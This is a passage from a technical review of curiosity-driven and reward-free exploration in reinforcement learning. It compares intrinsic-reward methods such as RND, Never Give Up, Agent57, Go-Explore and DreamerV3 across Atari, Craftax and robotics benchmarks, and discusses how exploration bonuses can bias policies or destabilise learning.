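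These are worst-case figures, and for the lock they are far too high. A lock with 20 positions and a dead end has 21 states, so for $\epsilon = 0.1$ the improved formula gives about 700 million episodes, compared with about a million for random trial. But the formula's figure grows much more slowly as the lock gets longer. With 40 positions, it gives about 22 billion episodes, while random trial needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average.

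An agent that explores without knowing the reward needs a number of episodes that grows with $S^2$, where $S$ is the number of states. If it knows the reward from the start, the number grows with $S$. In the worst case, exploring for every possible task in an environment with 21 states therefore takes roughly as many episodes as learning 21 tasks separately. However, Ridel and Cohen show that the extra factor of $S$ disappears from the main term if the later reward comes from a limited list fixed in advance.

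These proofs don't cover the deep networks in Plan2Explore. They assume a finite table of states that the agent can recognise and revisit, so that it can estimate each transition from repeated trials. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. If each image counts as a state, $S$ is so large that the bound is useless. A network can generalise from similar images, but the proofs don't bound its error on new ones.

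Some results go beyond tables. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies environments where transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. The number of episodes needed in these environments grows with $d^2$ whether or not the agent knows the reward. But a deep network has to learn its features. For a setting where the features are unknown, *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) lists a bound of $H^{22}d^7A^9/\epsilon^{10}$ episodes. Halving $\epsilon$ would multiply this bound by 1,024, compared with 4 in the table case. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether reward-free exploration works with deep networks.

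### Early results without a world model

The first large comparison, *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), had discouraging results. In its Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, agents explored for up to 2 million steps without reward and then had 100,000 steps to learn a task. The twelve tasks were divided equally among a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. A score of 100 per cent meant matching an agent trained on the task reward for 2 million steps.

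The best of the eight methods reached 40 to 70 per cent. When the agents saw images, ICM did better than the newer RND and ensemble disagreement. When they received body-sensor readings instead, most of the methods did about as well as starting from random weights. In 9 of 18 comparisons, scores on the later tasks stayed flat or fell as exploration went on.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) blames the poor results on these agents reusing their policy and critic in the new task. Both networks had trained to maximise an intrinsic reward, and a critic that estimates future novelty gives little information about how close an arm is to its target. Knowledge of the body's dynamics, which don't change between tasks, would have been more useful. Rajeswar and colleagues therefore ran the image version of the benchmark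 with agents that had a world model.

| Agent | Explored first? | World model? | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 17.7 |
| DreamerV2 | No | Yes | 28.2 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Yes | No | 39.0 |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 76.6 |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' agent | Yes | Yes | 93.6 |

Exploration raised the score by 21 points without a world model and by 48 with one. The paper's own agent also handled the change of task differently, always keeping the world model and discarding the critic. It kept the exploration policy for walking and running, where nearly every step earns reward, but not for reaching with the arm, because a policy that keeps heading for new places may miss the target. It also used the world model to search for good action sequences before acting. Adding these changes to Plan2Explore raised its score to 88.9, and switching to another curiosity reward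 added the remaining 4.7 points.

### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards in one framework

Most earlier studies compared only a few intrinsic rewards and often paired them with different learning algorithms. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 in the same DreamerV3 framework. Nine are forms of curiosity, four reward the agent for spreading its visits over many states, and eleven reward it for having distinct and reliable effects on the world. Each reward trains only the exploration policy, so it can affect the world model only through the data the agent collects.

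Keller and colleagues also varied how the world model learns its latent state. DreamerV3 trains the latent state to reconstruct the current observation. NE-Dreamer, the agent from Bredis and colleagues, predicts the encoder's features for the next observation. R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the encoder's features for the current observation. NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer don't have to reconstruct the image, so they need not use capacity on details such as background texture.

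The zero-shot tests compared each agent with one trained on the task reward. On 25 Control Suite tasks with body-sensor readings, after a million steps of exploration, many of the intrinsic rewards produced agents that reached 100 per cent of the task-trained agent's score. This figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so these agents may not have matched the task-trained agent on every task.

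Craftax was much harder for the agents, which saw only images. The experiments used a faster version of Crafter, the survival game that children and adults played in the study by Lidayan and colleagues. After 5 million steps of exploration, the agent with the best combination of reward and world model reached 51 per cent of the task-trained agent's score. Plain prediction error was among the more effective rewards, while many of the rewards for variety or control did no better than random actions.

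Keller and colleagues point to the structure of the game to explain the gap. Craftax achievements build on one another, and an agent that has never made a pickaxe has no data about what one does. In a simulated body, a policy can often combine movements the agent has already seen. Images alone probably don't explain the gap, because zero-shot transfer still worked well when the two-legged walker learned from images.

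In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm's success varied by task. RND reached 100 per cent success at operating the microwave. But none of the 24 rewards led to any success with the hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with the bottom burner, at a rate of 20 per cent.

Reconstruction generally worked best in the Control Suite and in Craftax. By contrast, Bredis and colleagues found that NE-Dreamer did far better than DreamerV3 on navigation tasks that require memory, but their agents had a task reward throughout. One possible explanation for the difference is that, before the task is known, it's unclear which details will matter, so a model that keeps most of them is safer.

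### Few-shot learning in Craftax

For the few-shot tests, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but gave the agent a new policy, critic and reward predictor. They trained these briefly in imagination, though too much of this training made later learning in Craftax worse. The agent then played for 500,000 steps with the task reward. Never Give Up combined with DreamerV3 scored highest, at 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and needed about 3.1 million to reach 15.8.

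This sixfold saving leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. Counting those, the curious agent took 5.5 million steps to reach a score that ordinary training reached in 3.1 million, so using the task reward from the start would have been quicker for a single task. If a second task in the same world benefited equally, the totals would be about even, at 6.0 and 6.2 million, and exploration would save steps from the third task on. Craftax had only one task reward, so the experiment did not test this. Exploration steps may also cost less than task steps if the main expense is having someone score the results.

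The 3.1 million figure is a rough estimate, because the two sides of the comparison used somewhat different evaluation procedures. It also comes from the best of 72 combinations of reward and world model, and choosing the best of so many tends to make it look better than it is.

Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up did well because its memory of the current episode complements the world model's memory. But in their version, Never Give Up's memory covers only the sequence being scored, which in imagination is a 15-step rollout, not the whole episode. It seems more likely that Never Give Up benefited from discouraging repetition within a rollout, although conditional information gain also does this and did less well on average.

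### Does a more elaborate curiosity reward help?

Keller and colleagues also averaged the few-shot results over nine settings. These are the walker with body sensors, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with all three kinds of world model. The gain in each setting is

$$100 \times \frac{J_{\text{explored}} - J_{\text{scratch}}}{J_{\text{task}}},$$

where $J_{\text{explored}}$ and $J_{\text{scratch}}$ are the scores with and without prior exploration after the same number of task steps, and $J_{\text{task}}$ is the score of an agent trained on the task. A gain of 17.7 per cent therefore means 17.7 per cent of the trained agent's score, not 17.7 per cent more than the agent that started from scratch.

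| Intrinsic reward | Average gain (%) |
|---|---|
| Proto-RL (variety of states) | +25.8 |
| Never Give Up | +23.8 |
| RND | +20.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | +19.8 |
| Plain prediction error | +17.7 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | +12.8 |
| Conditional information gain | +10.7 |
| APT variant (variety of states) | −1.7 |

Plain prediction error here is the error in predicting the world model's own latent state. ICM adds an encoder trained to infer actions, which helped a lot when the alternative was raw pixels. A world model's latent state already compresses the image, so ICM's encoder has less to improve and may discard something useful. The 5-point difference is only weak evidence that the encoder does harm, because the methods also differed in their settings and the results varied across the nine conditions.

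The 2-point advantage of disagreement over plain error is smaller still. Disagreement should help most when there is an added source of noise, but none of the nine settings had one. The comparison therefore shows only that plain error can be nearly as good when no noise is added.

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family of intrinsic rewards overall. That may be right, but their ranking compares the best four methods in each family, which favors curiosity because it had nine. The rewards for variety had only four, so their score had to include the poor APT variant. Proto-RL, which has the highest average in the table, rewards the agent for reaching states far from those it remembers, not for prediction error.

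### Thirteen language agents on an island

Exploration can also prepare an agent without changing its weights. Cloos and colleagues left 13 language-model agents on an island for 30 hours with no task and no reward, not even for prediction error. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and kept notes in text files. Five more agents weren't given the instructions that described the first 13 as curious, but they took up a similar range of activities, so the tendency to explore probably came mostly from the model's earlier training. Agents built on two other companies' models did much less.

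Cloos and colleagues then gave each of the 13 agents an hour to pursue each of four goals, and compared them with 13 agents that had empty notes. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. When the goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the experienced agents and two of the newcomers built more than two. The island starts with enough blocks for two towers, but almost all the experienced agents had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough creates more blocks. The groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

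Deleting all mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes cut its average from six towers to two and left its other scores unchanged, which is good evidence that the skill was stored in the notes. But the newcomers had spent no earlier time on the island, so the experiment can't show whether free exploration is better preparation than 30 hours of assigned practice. Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had written that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. It built taller towers after the researchers erased this note.

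## Does curiosity help when task rewards are rare?

When task rewards are rare, an agent can train on the sum of the task reward and a curiosity reward, often called an exploration bonus. Researchers test whether the bonus helps by comparing the agent's task score with that of an agent trained on the task reward alone. The first such comparisons favoured curiosity by a wide margin, but they covered only a few tasks. Much of the advantage disappeared when other researchers tried the same bonuses on more games with a stronger learning algorithm.

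### Finding the vest in Doom

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues made their Doom task harder in stages by starting the agent farther from the vest. In the easiest version, the agent started at one of 17 places chosen at random, some of them close to the vest. In the other two, it always started 270 steps away and 350 steps away, respectively. The agent without curiosity used the same learning algorithm as the curious agent, A3C, and explored by taking occasional random actions.

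Both agents learned the easiest version, but the one with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) learned it faster than A3C alone. When they started 270 steps from the vest, A3C alone never learned to find it, while the ICM agent learned to find it every time. At 350 steps, the ICM agent succeeded fully in two of its three runs, while A3C alone and a version of ICM that predicted raw pixels failed completely.

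Pathak and colleagues also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the vest from 270 steps away. This makes it unlikely that just any extra reward would have worked. The learning algorithm also mattered. TRPO, another reward-driven algorithm, averaged 26 per cent success from the same starting point without curiosity.

A curiosity bonus could not get an agent past every obstacle. When Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on curiosity alone in Super Mario Bros., it got stuck at a pit 38 per cent of the way through the first level. Jumping the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that has never made the jump has no experience of what lies beyond it, so the novelty there can't affect its training. The pit is like the keypad version of the lock, where partial progress shows no result.

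### Random network distillation and Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration. The player searches an underground maze for keys and treasure, and the first level has 24 rooms. In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained an agent on the game's score plus the random network distillation (RND) bonus for 1.97 billion frames, about a year of play at 60 frames a second. It averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. One run of a related experiment visited all 24 rooms and finished the level.

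They also tried a bonus based on next-state prediction, keeping the rest of the method the same. That agent scored 400, far below the agent with no bonus. The researchers had set the emulator to repeat the previous action at random so that agents couldn't memorise a fixed sequence of moves. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the neighbouring room, and it learned to go back and forth across the boundary. This behaviour is an example of the noisy-TV problem, and it eliminated nearly all of the agent's score.

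RND avoided that trap but had other weaknesses. Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it tended to keep interacting with dangerous objects, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

The agent also rarely finished the level, which has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each works only once. The player must save two keys for the last two doors, which stand one behind the other, and so has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would give points immediately. The RND bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points.

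Results in the other five games were mixed. The bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,859 in Venture and from 105 to 8,666 in Private Eye. It made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! no agent found any positive reward.

### The same bonuses across sixty games

The strongest evidence against these bonuses comes from Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They tested every bonus with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, for 200 million frames per game. The baseline was Rainbow with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, where the agent takes a small share of its actions at random and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. The random share fell to 1 per cent early in training.

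The average scores below are for the seven Atari games that an earlier study classified as having sparse rewards and being hard to explore. The visit-count bonus is smaller for screens that a statistical model rates as familiar.

| Game | No bonus | RND | ICM | Visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 5,028 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 5,277 |
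| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,442 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,356 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 1,623 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −1.8 | −35.9 | −6.5 |

All three bonuses helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge and hardly at all in the other six games. Over the full set of 60, RND scored above the baseline in 25 games, below it in 34, and tied it in one. Many of those differences are small, but some are large. In Chopper Command, a shooting game with frequent rewards, RND lowered the score from 12,578 to 2,675.

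Before this study, researchers usually tuned a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, including the weight $\beta$ that multiplies it, and then tested it with the same settings on other hard Atari games. A weight chosen for a game that needs a lot of exploration could easily be too large for one that needs less. New papers also tended to change the learning algorithm and the amount of training along with the bonus, so it was hard to tell which change had raised the score. RND's original result used about 20 times as many frames as the earlier visit-count method. With equal training and the same learner, the two methods scored about the same.

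Tuning was only part of the problem. Ali Taïga and colleagues chose new settings for RND and visit counts using five other games, and the bonuses still gave little benefit outside a few games. The test is weaker for RND, because the new search selected the same weight $\beta$ as the old one. That match does suggest that the original weight wasn't specific to Montezuma's Revenge, and that the game itself was the exception. On the hard games, only RND in Montezuma's Revenge improved when they extended the runs to a billion frames.

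The bonus may have looked more useful for Venture and Private Eye in the original RND results because the baseline was weaker. PPO without a bonus scored 0 and 105 on these games after nearly two billion frames, while Rainbow without a bonus scored 1,592 and 26,039 after a tenth as many. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's memory may provide some of the same benefit as a bonus. Rainbow stores past experience and replays the most informative parts more often, so it can learn a lot from a single lucky success. This can't help an agent that never succeeds, and Montezuma's Revenge is much closer to that case.

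The study may still understate what the complete RND method can do. To isolate the bonuses, it left out improvements their inventors had combined with them, such as RND's separate value estimates for curiosity and task reward. A practitioner would use those improvements with RND, although they don't improve the bonus itself.

### Never Give Up and Agent57

Never Give Up multiplies RND's measure of novelty by a second one, which resets at the start of each episode. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built it on R2D2, a learning algorithm that runs many copies of a game at once, and trained it for 35 billion frames per game. They also ran R2D2 without curiosity and with RND alone, so the comparison is fairer than most.

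| Game | No curiosity | RND | Never Give Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | −3.5 | −0.5 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 32,500 | 19,500 | 100,000 |
| Gravitar | 13,300 | 15,600 | 14,100 |
| Venture | 2,000 | 2,700 | 1,700 |
| Solaris | 6,000 | 4,300 | 4,900 |

The agent was the first to get a positive score in Pitfall! without human demonstrations, hand-designed features or control over the emulator's state. It had to cross 14 rooms before its first reward, and it explored 46 rooms in an average episode. Random actions would almost never get that far.

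But this success is weak evidence that prediction error works as a reward. RND alone found no rewards in Pitfall!, and a version of Never Give Up without RND scored highest, at 15,200, though its results varied widely between runs. The difference came from Never Give Up's memory of places visited in the current episode, which works much like a visit count.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) improved Never Give Up until it beat a standard human score in all 57 games of a common Atari benchmark. The agent passed that score in 51 games within the first 5 billion frames. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play.

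Skiing is hard because of delayed reward rather than exploration. The game gives its reward only at the end of the run, and missing a gate adds five seconds to the time, so the agent has to connect a mistake with a much later penalty. This requires a discount factor very close to 1. R2D2 with a discount factor of 0.9999 beat the human score in Skiing without curiosity, but the same setting made learning unstable in other games. Agent57 therefore has a controller that tries different combinations of discount factor and curiosity weight, and favours those that have recently earned the most task reward.

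Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also gave R2D2 a controller that adjusted only the discount factor. Without a curiosity reward, this agent beat the human score in 54 games, three more than Never Give Up. The only agent to beat the human score in all 57 games did use curiosity, but much of the improvement came from learning better from rewards the agent had already found.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* describes a successor to Agent57 that uses the same general kind of curiosity reward but needs far less experience. In Alien, for example, the successor scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, whereas Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion. Since the curiosity rewards were similar, most of that gain presumably came from other parts of the agent.

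### BYOL-Explore

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest case for next-state prediction in particular. Its world model predicts features of future observations, and the prediction error is the curiosity reward. A slowly updated copy of the model's own encoder produces these features, so they improve as the model learns.

The prediction-error bonus was tested on eight tasks in a simulated 3-D world. In each, the agent sees only a first-person view and has to handle several objects in the right order to reach an apple, the only source of reward. Shapes, colours and positions change every episode. The R2D2 agent never received a positive reward on any of the eight, and earlier agents that made significant progress had needed human demonstrations. With the bonus, a single agent trained on all eight tasks at once reached human level on most of them.

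Guo and colleagues also tested ten hard Atari games. With each game's score capped at the human level, BYOL-Explore's average came close to the cap. It did better than RND, ICM and the task reward alone. All four used the same learning algorithm, so the main objection that Ali Taïga and colleagues raised against earlier work does not apply here.

The world model and the policy shared part of their network, so learning to predict might have given the policy better features. But the bonus seems to have helped too, because the agent still beat all the alternatives in Atari when Guo and colleagues trained the two networks separately. Replacing the learned features with fixed random ones made the results much worse, whereas in the large-scale study of curiosity without task rewards, random features did about as well as learned ones.

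### Exploration without a prediction error

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses no curiosity reward. It keeps an archive of situations the agent has reached, grouping similar screens. It repeatedly chooses a situation from the archive, returns to it, takes random actions from there, and saves anything new. The original version returns by loading a saved emulator state. A second stage then trains a policy to reproduce the best routes reliably.

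On the lock with 20 positions, an agent that saved each new position would only have to guess one move at a time. A random guess is right half the time, so the agent would need about 40 attempts on average instead of a million. A curiosity reward can also lead an agent back to the newest position, but the agent has to learn the route and repeat it without error each time.

Go-Explore scored about 400,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, according to Ali Taïga and colleagues, or about fifty times RND's original score, but the comparison is uneven. *Agent57* groups Go-Explore with methods that sidestep exploration by using hand-designed features or other special knowledge. Go-Explore also reloads earlier states of the game, which a robot can't do in the physical world, although a later version learned a policy for returning to saved situations. Still, the method shows that an agent's ability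 to return reliably to the edge of what it has explored can matter more than how it measures novelty.

DreamerV3, the world-model agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, also completed a well-known exploration task without curiosity. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a sequence of easier training tasks. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone with it, and keep making better tools until they have an iron pickaxe, which can break diamond ore.

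An entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy's choices random, helped drive DreamerV3's exploration. DreamerV3 scales down large returns but doesn't scale up small ones, so the bonus has a relatively strong influence while rewards are scarce, and the agent keeps trying different actions. The bonus doesn't depend on the world model's prediction error. The world model supplied imagined rollouts for training the policy.

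The second was the task reward, which was less sparse than a reward for the diamond alone. The agent received a reward of 1 for each of 12 items, from the first log to the diamond, plus small rewards and penalties for gaining and losing health. If the lock gave a reward at every fifth position, an agent that perfectly learned each section before going on would need about 32 attempts per section, or 128 in all. The 12 item rewards divided the search for a diamond in much the same way, and they were chosen by someone who knew the route. DreamerV3's success is therefore strong evidence that random choices and a good learner can be enough once a designer has marked the intermediate steps. It doesn't show how the agent would have done if only the diamond had been rewarded.

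### How a bonus can change the best policy

In the earlier vest example, an agent with too large a curiosity weight earned more by wandering than by finding the vest. A bonus can also make an agent choose the worse of two ways to finish a task. Suppose an agent can take either of two paths of equal length. The left path ends with a task reward of 1 and the right path with 0.8. The curiosity rewards along the way add up to 0.1 on the left and 0.5 on the right, which passes a flickering screen. With no discounting and $\beta = 1$, the totals are

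$$\text{left: } 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, \qquad \text{right: } 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.$$

The agent should go left to do its task well, but training on the sum teaches it to go right.

*Agent57* includes an experiment with a sharper conflict. An agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. The best policy for the task is to walk straight to the coin, but with a curiosity reward for visiting new squares, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit all the other squares. The conflict would largely disappear if the episode continued after the agent took the coin, since the agent could then explore.

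A curiosity bonus can also work against the task reward in real games. In Surround, the player tries to trap an opponent, and succeeding sends both back to the start. An agent therefore sees more new positions by wandering than by winning, and Never Give Up played about as badly as a random policy. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, an early version of Never Give Up that trained only one policy, with the bonus always included, scored −9.4. The same learning algorithm without curiosity scored 20.9.

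### Ways to remove the bias

One remedy is to let the bonus fade. In the two-path example, the world model learns more about the right path as the agent keeps taking it, so the bonus there shrinks. Once the bonus falls below 0.3, the left path has the higher total and the agent should switch. But if the flickering screen accounts for 0.35 of the bonus and is truly random, the bonus never falls that far. A designer can instead reduce $\beta$ on a schedule. The left path becomes better when $\beta$ drops below 0.5, even if the curiosity rewards don't fade. The schedule is hard to choose because if $\beta$ reaches zero before the agent has found the task reward, the agent goes back to exploring at random.

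Potential-based shaping removes the bias by construction. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add any reward of the following form without changing which policies are best:

$$F_t = \gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Here $\Phi$, the potential, gives a number to each state. The agent gains reward as it moves to states with a higher potential and loses it when it moves to lower ones. Over an episode of $T$ steps, everything in between cancels:

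$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which doesn't depend on what the agent does. Suppose the flickering screen has a potential of 0.5 and both ends of the path have zero. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent gains 0.5 going to the screen and loses 0.5 leaving it. The left path is still better by 0.2.

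This guarantee removes the reward for seeking novelty, because an agent that enters a new room and leaves again gets no shaping reward overall. Shaping can still speed up learning by moving some of the reward earlier, which is most useful when $\Phi$ is high near the goal. A designer who knows where the goal is can write such a potential, but a measure of novelty won't necessarily be high there. Ordinary curiosity rewards aren't potential-based, because they reward surprising transitions and don't subtract anything when the agent leaves.

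Eric Chen and colleagues proposed a third approach in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2022). They maximise the sum of both rewards, subject to the constraint that the policy must earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. If $J_E$ is a policy's expected task return and $J_{E+I}$ its return from both rewards, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi').$$

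The best possible task return is unknown, so the method also trains a second policy on the task reward alone and compares the two. In practice, the curious policy trains on

$$(1+\alpha)\, r_t^{e} + r_t^{i},$$

where $\alpha$ rises when the curious policy earns less task reward than the other and falls when it earns more. In the two-path example, with $\alpha = 0$ the agent goes right and falls 0.2 short of the task-only policy, so $\alpha$ grows. When it passes 1, the left path has the higher total and the agent switches. While neither policy has found any task reward, there is no gap between them and curiosity remains free to guide the search.

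Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. The method seems well suited to the problem that Ali Taïga and colleagues found, since it reduces the influence of curiosity in games where it isn't needed. However, it only guarantees matching the task-only policy. If that policy gets only 0.8 because it never tried the left path, matching it doesn't prevent the same failure.

Never Give Up's remedy is to train a separate policy with $\beta = 0$ and use that one for the task. With 32 policies, it scored 19.6 in Pong. But all 32 share one network, and in the coin experiment the policy for the task got worse as the largest curiosity weight increased. A single network had to represent very different values for nearly opposite behaviours. Agent57 uses separate networks to estimate the two kinds of return:

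$$Q = Q_E + \beta\, Q_I.$$

$Q$ is the expected return for taking a given action in a given state. This made the task policy far less sensitive to the curiosity weight in the coin experiment and brought the agent close to a perfect score in Surround. However, training many policies takes computation, and Never Give Up with 32 policies still scored well below the agent without curiosity in Breakout and Beam Rider.

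### The comparison in robotics and language models

There is less evidence from robots than from games. In *Deep intrinsically motivated continuous actor-critic for efficient robotic visuomotor skill learning*, Hafez, Weber and colleagues (2019) trained a humanoid robot to reach for and grasp objects, rewarding it for the learning progress of a group of world models. Their method beat the alternatives they tested, under both dense and sparse task rewards. It also included a new way of learning visual features, so the gain can't all be credited to curiosity.

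More recent work hasn't revived the early enthusiasm for adding a bonus to every task. Joseph and colleagues showed in noisy grid worlds how much the choice of bonus can matter, and Keller and colleagues found in Craftax that exploring without rewards first wasn't worthwhile for a single task. A bonus is most likely to be worth adding when the agent would otherwise see almost no reward, when the route to the reward passes through states it can recognise as new, and when the designer can't supply intermediate rewards or save and reload states.

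Language models change the first of those conditions, because their earlier training often lets them succeed occasionally from the beginning. They can still explore too little, because training on rewards for correct answers tends to make a model repeat approaches that already work and give less varied answers. *CDE: Curiosity-Driven Exploration for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Large Language Models* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds two bonuses to counter this. One is larger when the model assigned a low probability to its own answer, and the other is larger when several estimates of the answer's value disagree. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the bonuses raised scores by about 3 points over the standard algorithms GRPO and PPO.

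This is a modest gain, and neither bonus measures next-state prediction error. When a model solves a mathematics problem by itself, the next state is the text so far plus whatever the model has just written, so a world model has nothing to predict. An agent using a terminal or a website gets a response from outside, so a next-state curiosity reward is possible there. It would have the usual problem with noise, since a command that prints random characters could be the most surprising one available.

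## How stable is learning from a model's own error?

Unlike a task reward, a curiosity reward can score the same transition differently over the course of training, because it depends on the world model's prediction error, which changes with every update to the model. The critic therefore has to estimate returns that change while it learns. This makes training fragile in several ways, and a designer can fix only some of them.

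### A critic that lags behind

Suppose an agent walks through three places, A, B and C, and then through a door, which gives the only curiosity reward. The reward is 1 on the first visit and halves on each later visit. The critic's estimates start at 0. After each step, the critic sets its estimate for the place the agent just left to the reward for that step plus its current estimate for the next place, without discounting.

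| | Estimate at A | Estimate at B | Estimate at C | Door's next reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After visit 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After visit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After visit 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

After three visits, the estimates at C, B and A are two, four and eight times the door's next reward. If the door had given a constant reward of 1, all three would have been correct by then.

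Real algorithms usually lag less than this, because most of them update the critic with rewards from many steps at once. Agents that train in imagination can also recompute each reward with the latest model, as those of Keller and colleagues do. But faster updates don't remove the cause, which Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, describe as missing information. The usual convergence guarantees assume that the reward depends in a fixed way on what the agent can observe. A curiosity reward also depends on the model's current weights $\phi_t$, which the agent can't observe:

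$$r_t = B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1} \mid \phi_t).$$

They compare this to a task whose rewards differ between odd and even time steps. If an agent can't tell which kind of step it is on, the rewards seem to change for no reason, and no fixed rule for choosing actions is best. The agent has the same problem with the door, which looks identical on the first visit and the tenth.

### A reward that fades too soon

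The policy has a limited number of visits to learn from a novel place before the reward there is gone. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of parallel games for random network distillation (RND), they addressed this by keeping the predictor's training batch at the size used for 32 games. The bonus then faded at the same rate per update while the policy trained on more experience. The average score in Montezuma's Revenge was 10,070 with 1,024 games and 7,570 with 32. This fits the idea that the policy needs plenty of experience before the bonus fades, but the larger run also had about ten times as many frames in total.

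A fading bonus can also undo what an agent has learned. When the same researchers trained agents on the RND bonus alone, four of the five runs in one setting reached a best score of 6,700, but the scores didn't stay high. The agents got their best scores by interacting with certain objects, and once those interactions became repetitive, they had no reason to continue.

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) varied the rate of fading in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*. One of their test environments, DeepSea, is a square grid that works much like the lock. The agent drops one row per step and must move right every time to reach a reward of 1 in the far corner, with a small penalty for each move right. Bonuses that faded quickly had too little effect on exploration, while bonuses that faded slowly disrupted learning of the task. The right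 rate depends on the task, so researchers usually search for it. Schäfer and colleagues object that this search is itself a form of exploration, because the chosen settings may steer the agent towards the solution and the success is then attributed to the bonus.

However, how fast the bonus's own networks train may matter less than this suggests. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compared eight intrinsic rewards while keeping the learning algorithm fixed. In Super Mario Bros. without task rewards and a grid world where the agent has to get through a locked door, they trained the bonus's networks at every policy update, or at only 50, 10 or 1 per cent of them, and no setting was generally best.

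### Losing the frontier

Sometimes the agent still has novel places to find but no longer knows how to reach them. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this detachment and gives the example of an agent that starts between two mazes. The agent explores part of the west maze, then switches to the east maze and trains there for a long time. By the time nothing in the east maze is novel, its policy may have forgotten the route through the west maze. The places along that route are already familiar, so they give almost no bonus, even though many novel places lie beyond them.

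*First return, then explore* (2020) adds that the agent must relearn the route without the bonus that helped it the first time. An agent that needed the bonus to find the frontier probably won't find it again. On the lock, an agent that reached position 12 and then forgot everything would need about 4,096 random attempts to get back.

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes detachment to the combination of a distant reward and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it trains on new data. An agent that remembered the route could still go back for the distant reward, but random exploratory actions could make it fail on the way. If each step carries a 5 per cent chance of a fatal random action, the agent completes a 50-step route only 8 per cent of the time.

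The argument is convincing, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Go-Explore* presents its two mazes as a hypothetical example, and *First return, then explore* offers detachment as a hypothesis about earlier algorithms. Go-Explore's high scores fit the hypothesis, but other differences between the method and curiosity could also explain them. Never Give Up partly avoids the problem because its bonus for familiar places returns at the start of every episode.

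### Old places that become novel again

The world model can also forget, which raises its error in places the agent already knows. Suppose a visit to one room lowers the error there from 0.5 to 0.25, and training on a second room raises it back to 0.5. If the same happens to the error in the second room, an agent that alternates between them receives a reward of 0.5 per visit forever, as it could from a noisy television, even though nothing in the rooms is random.

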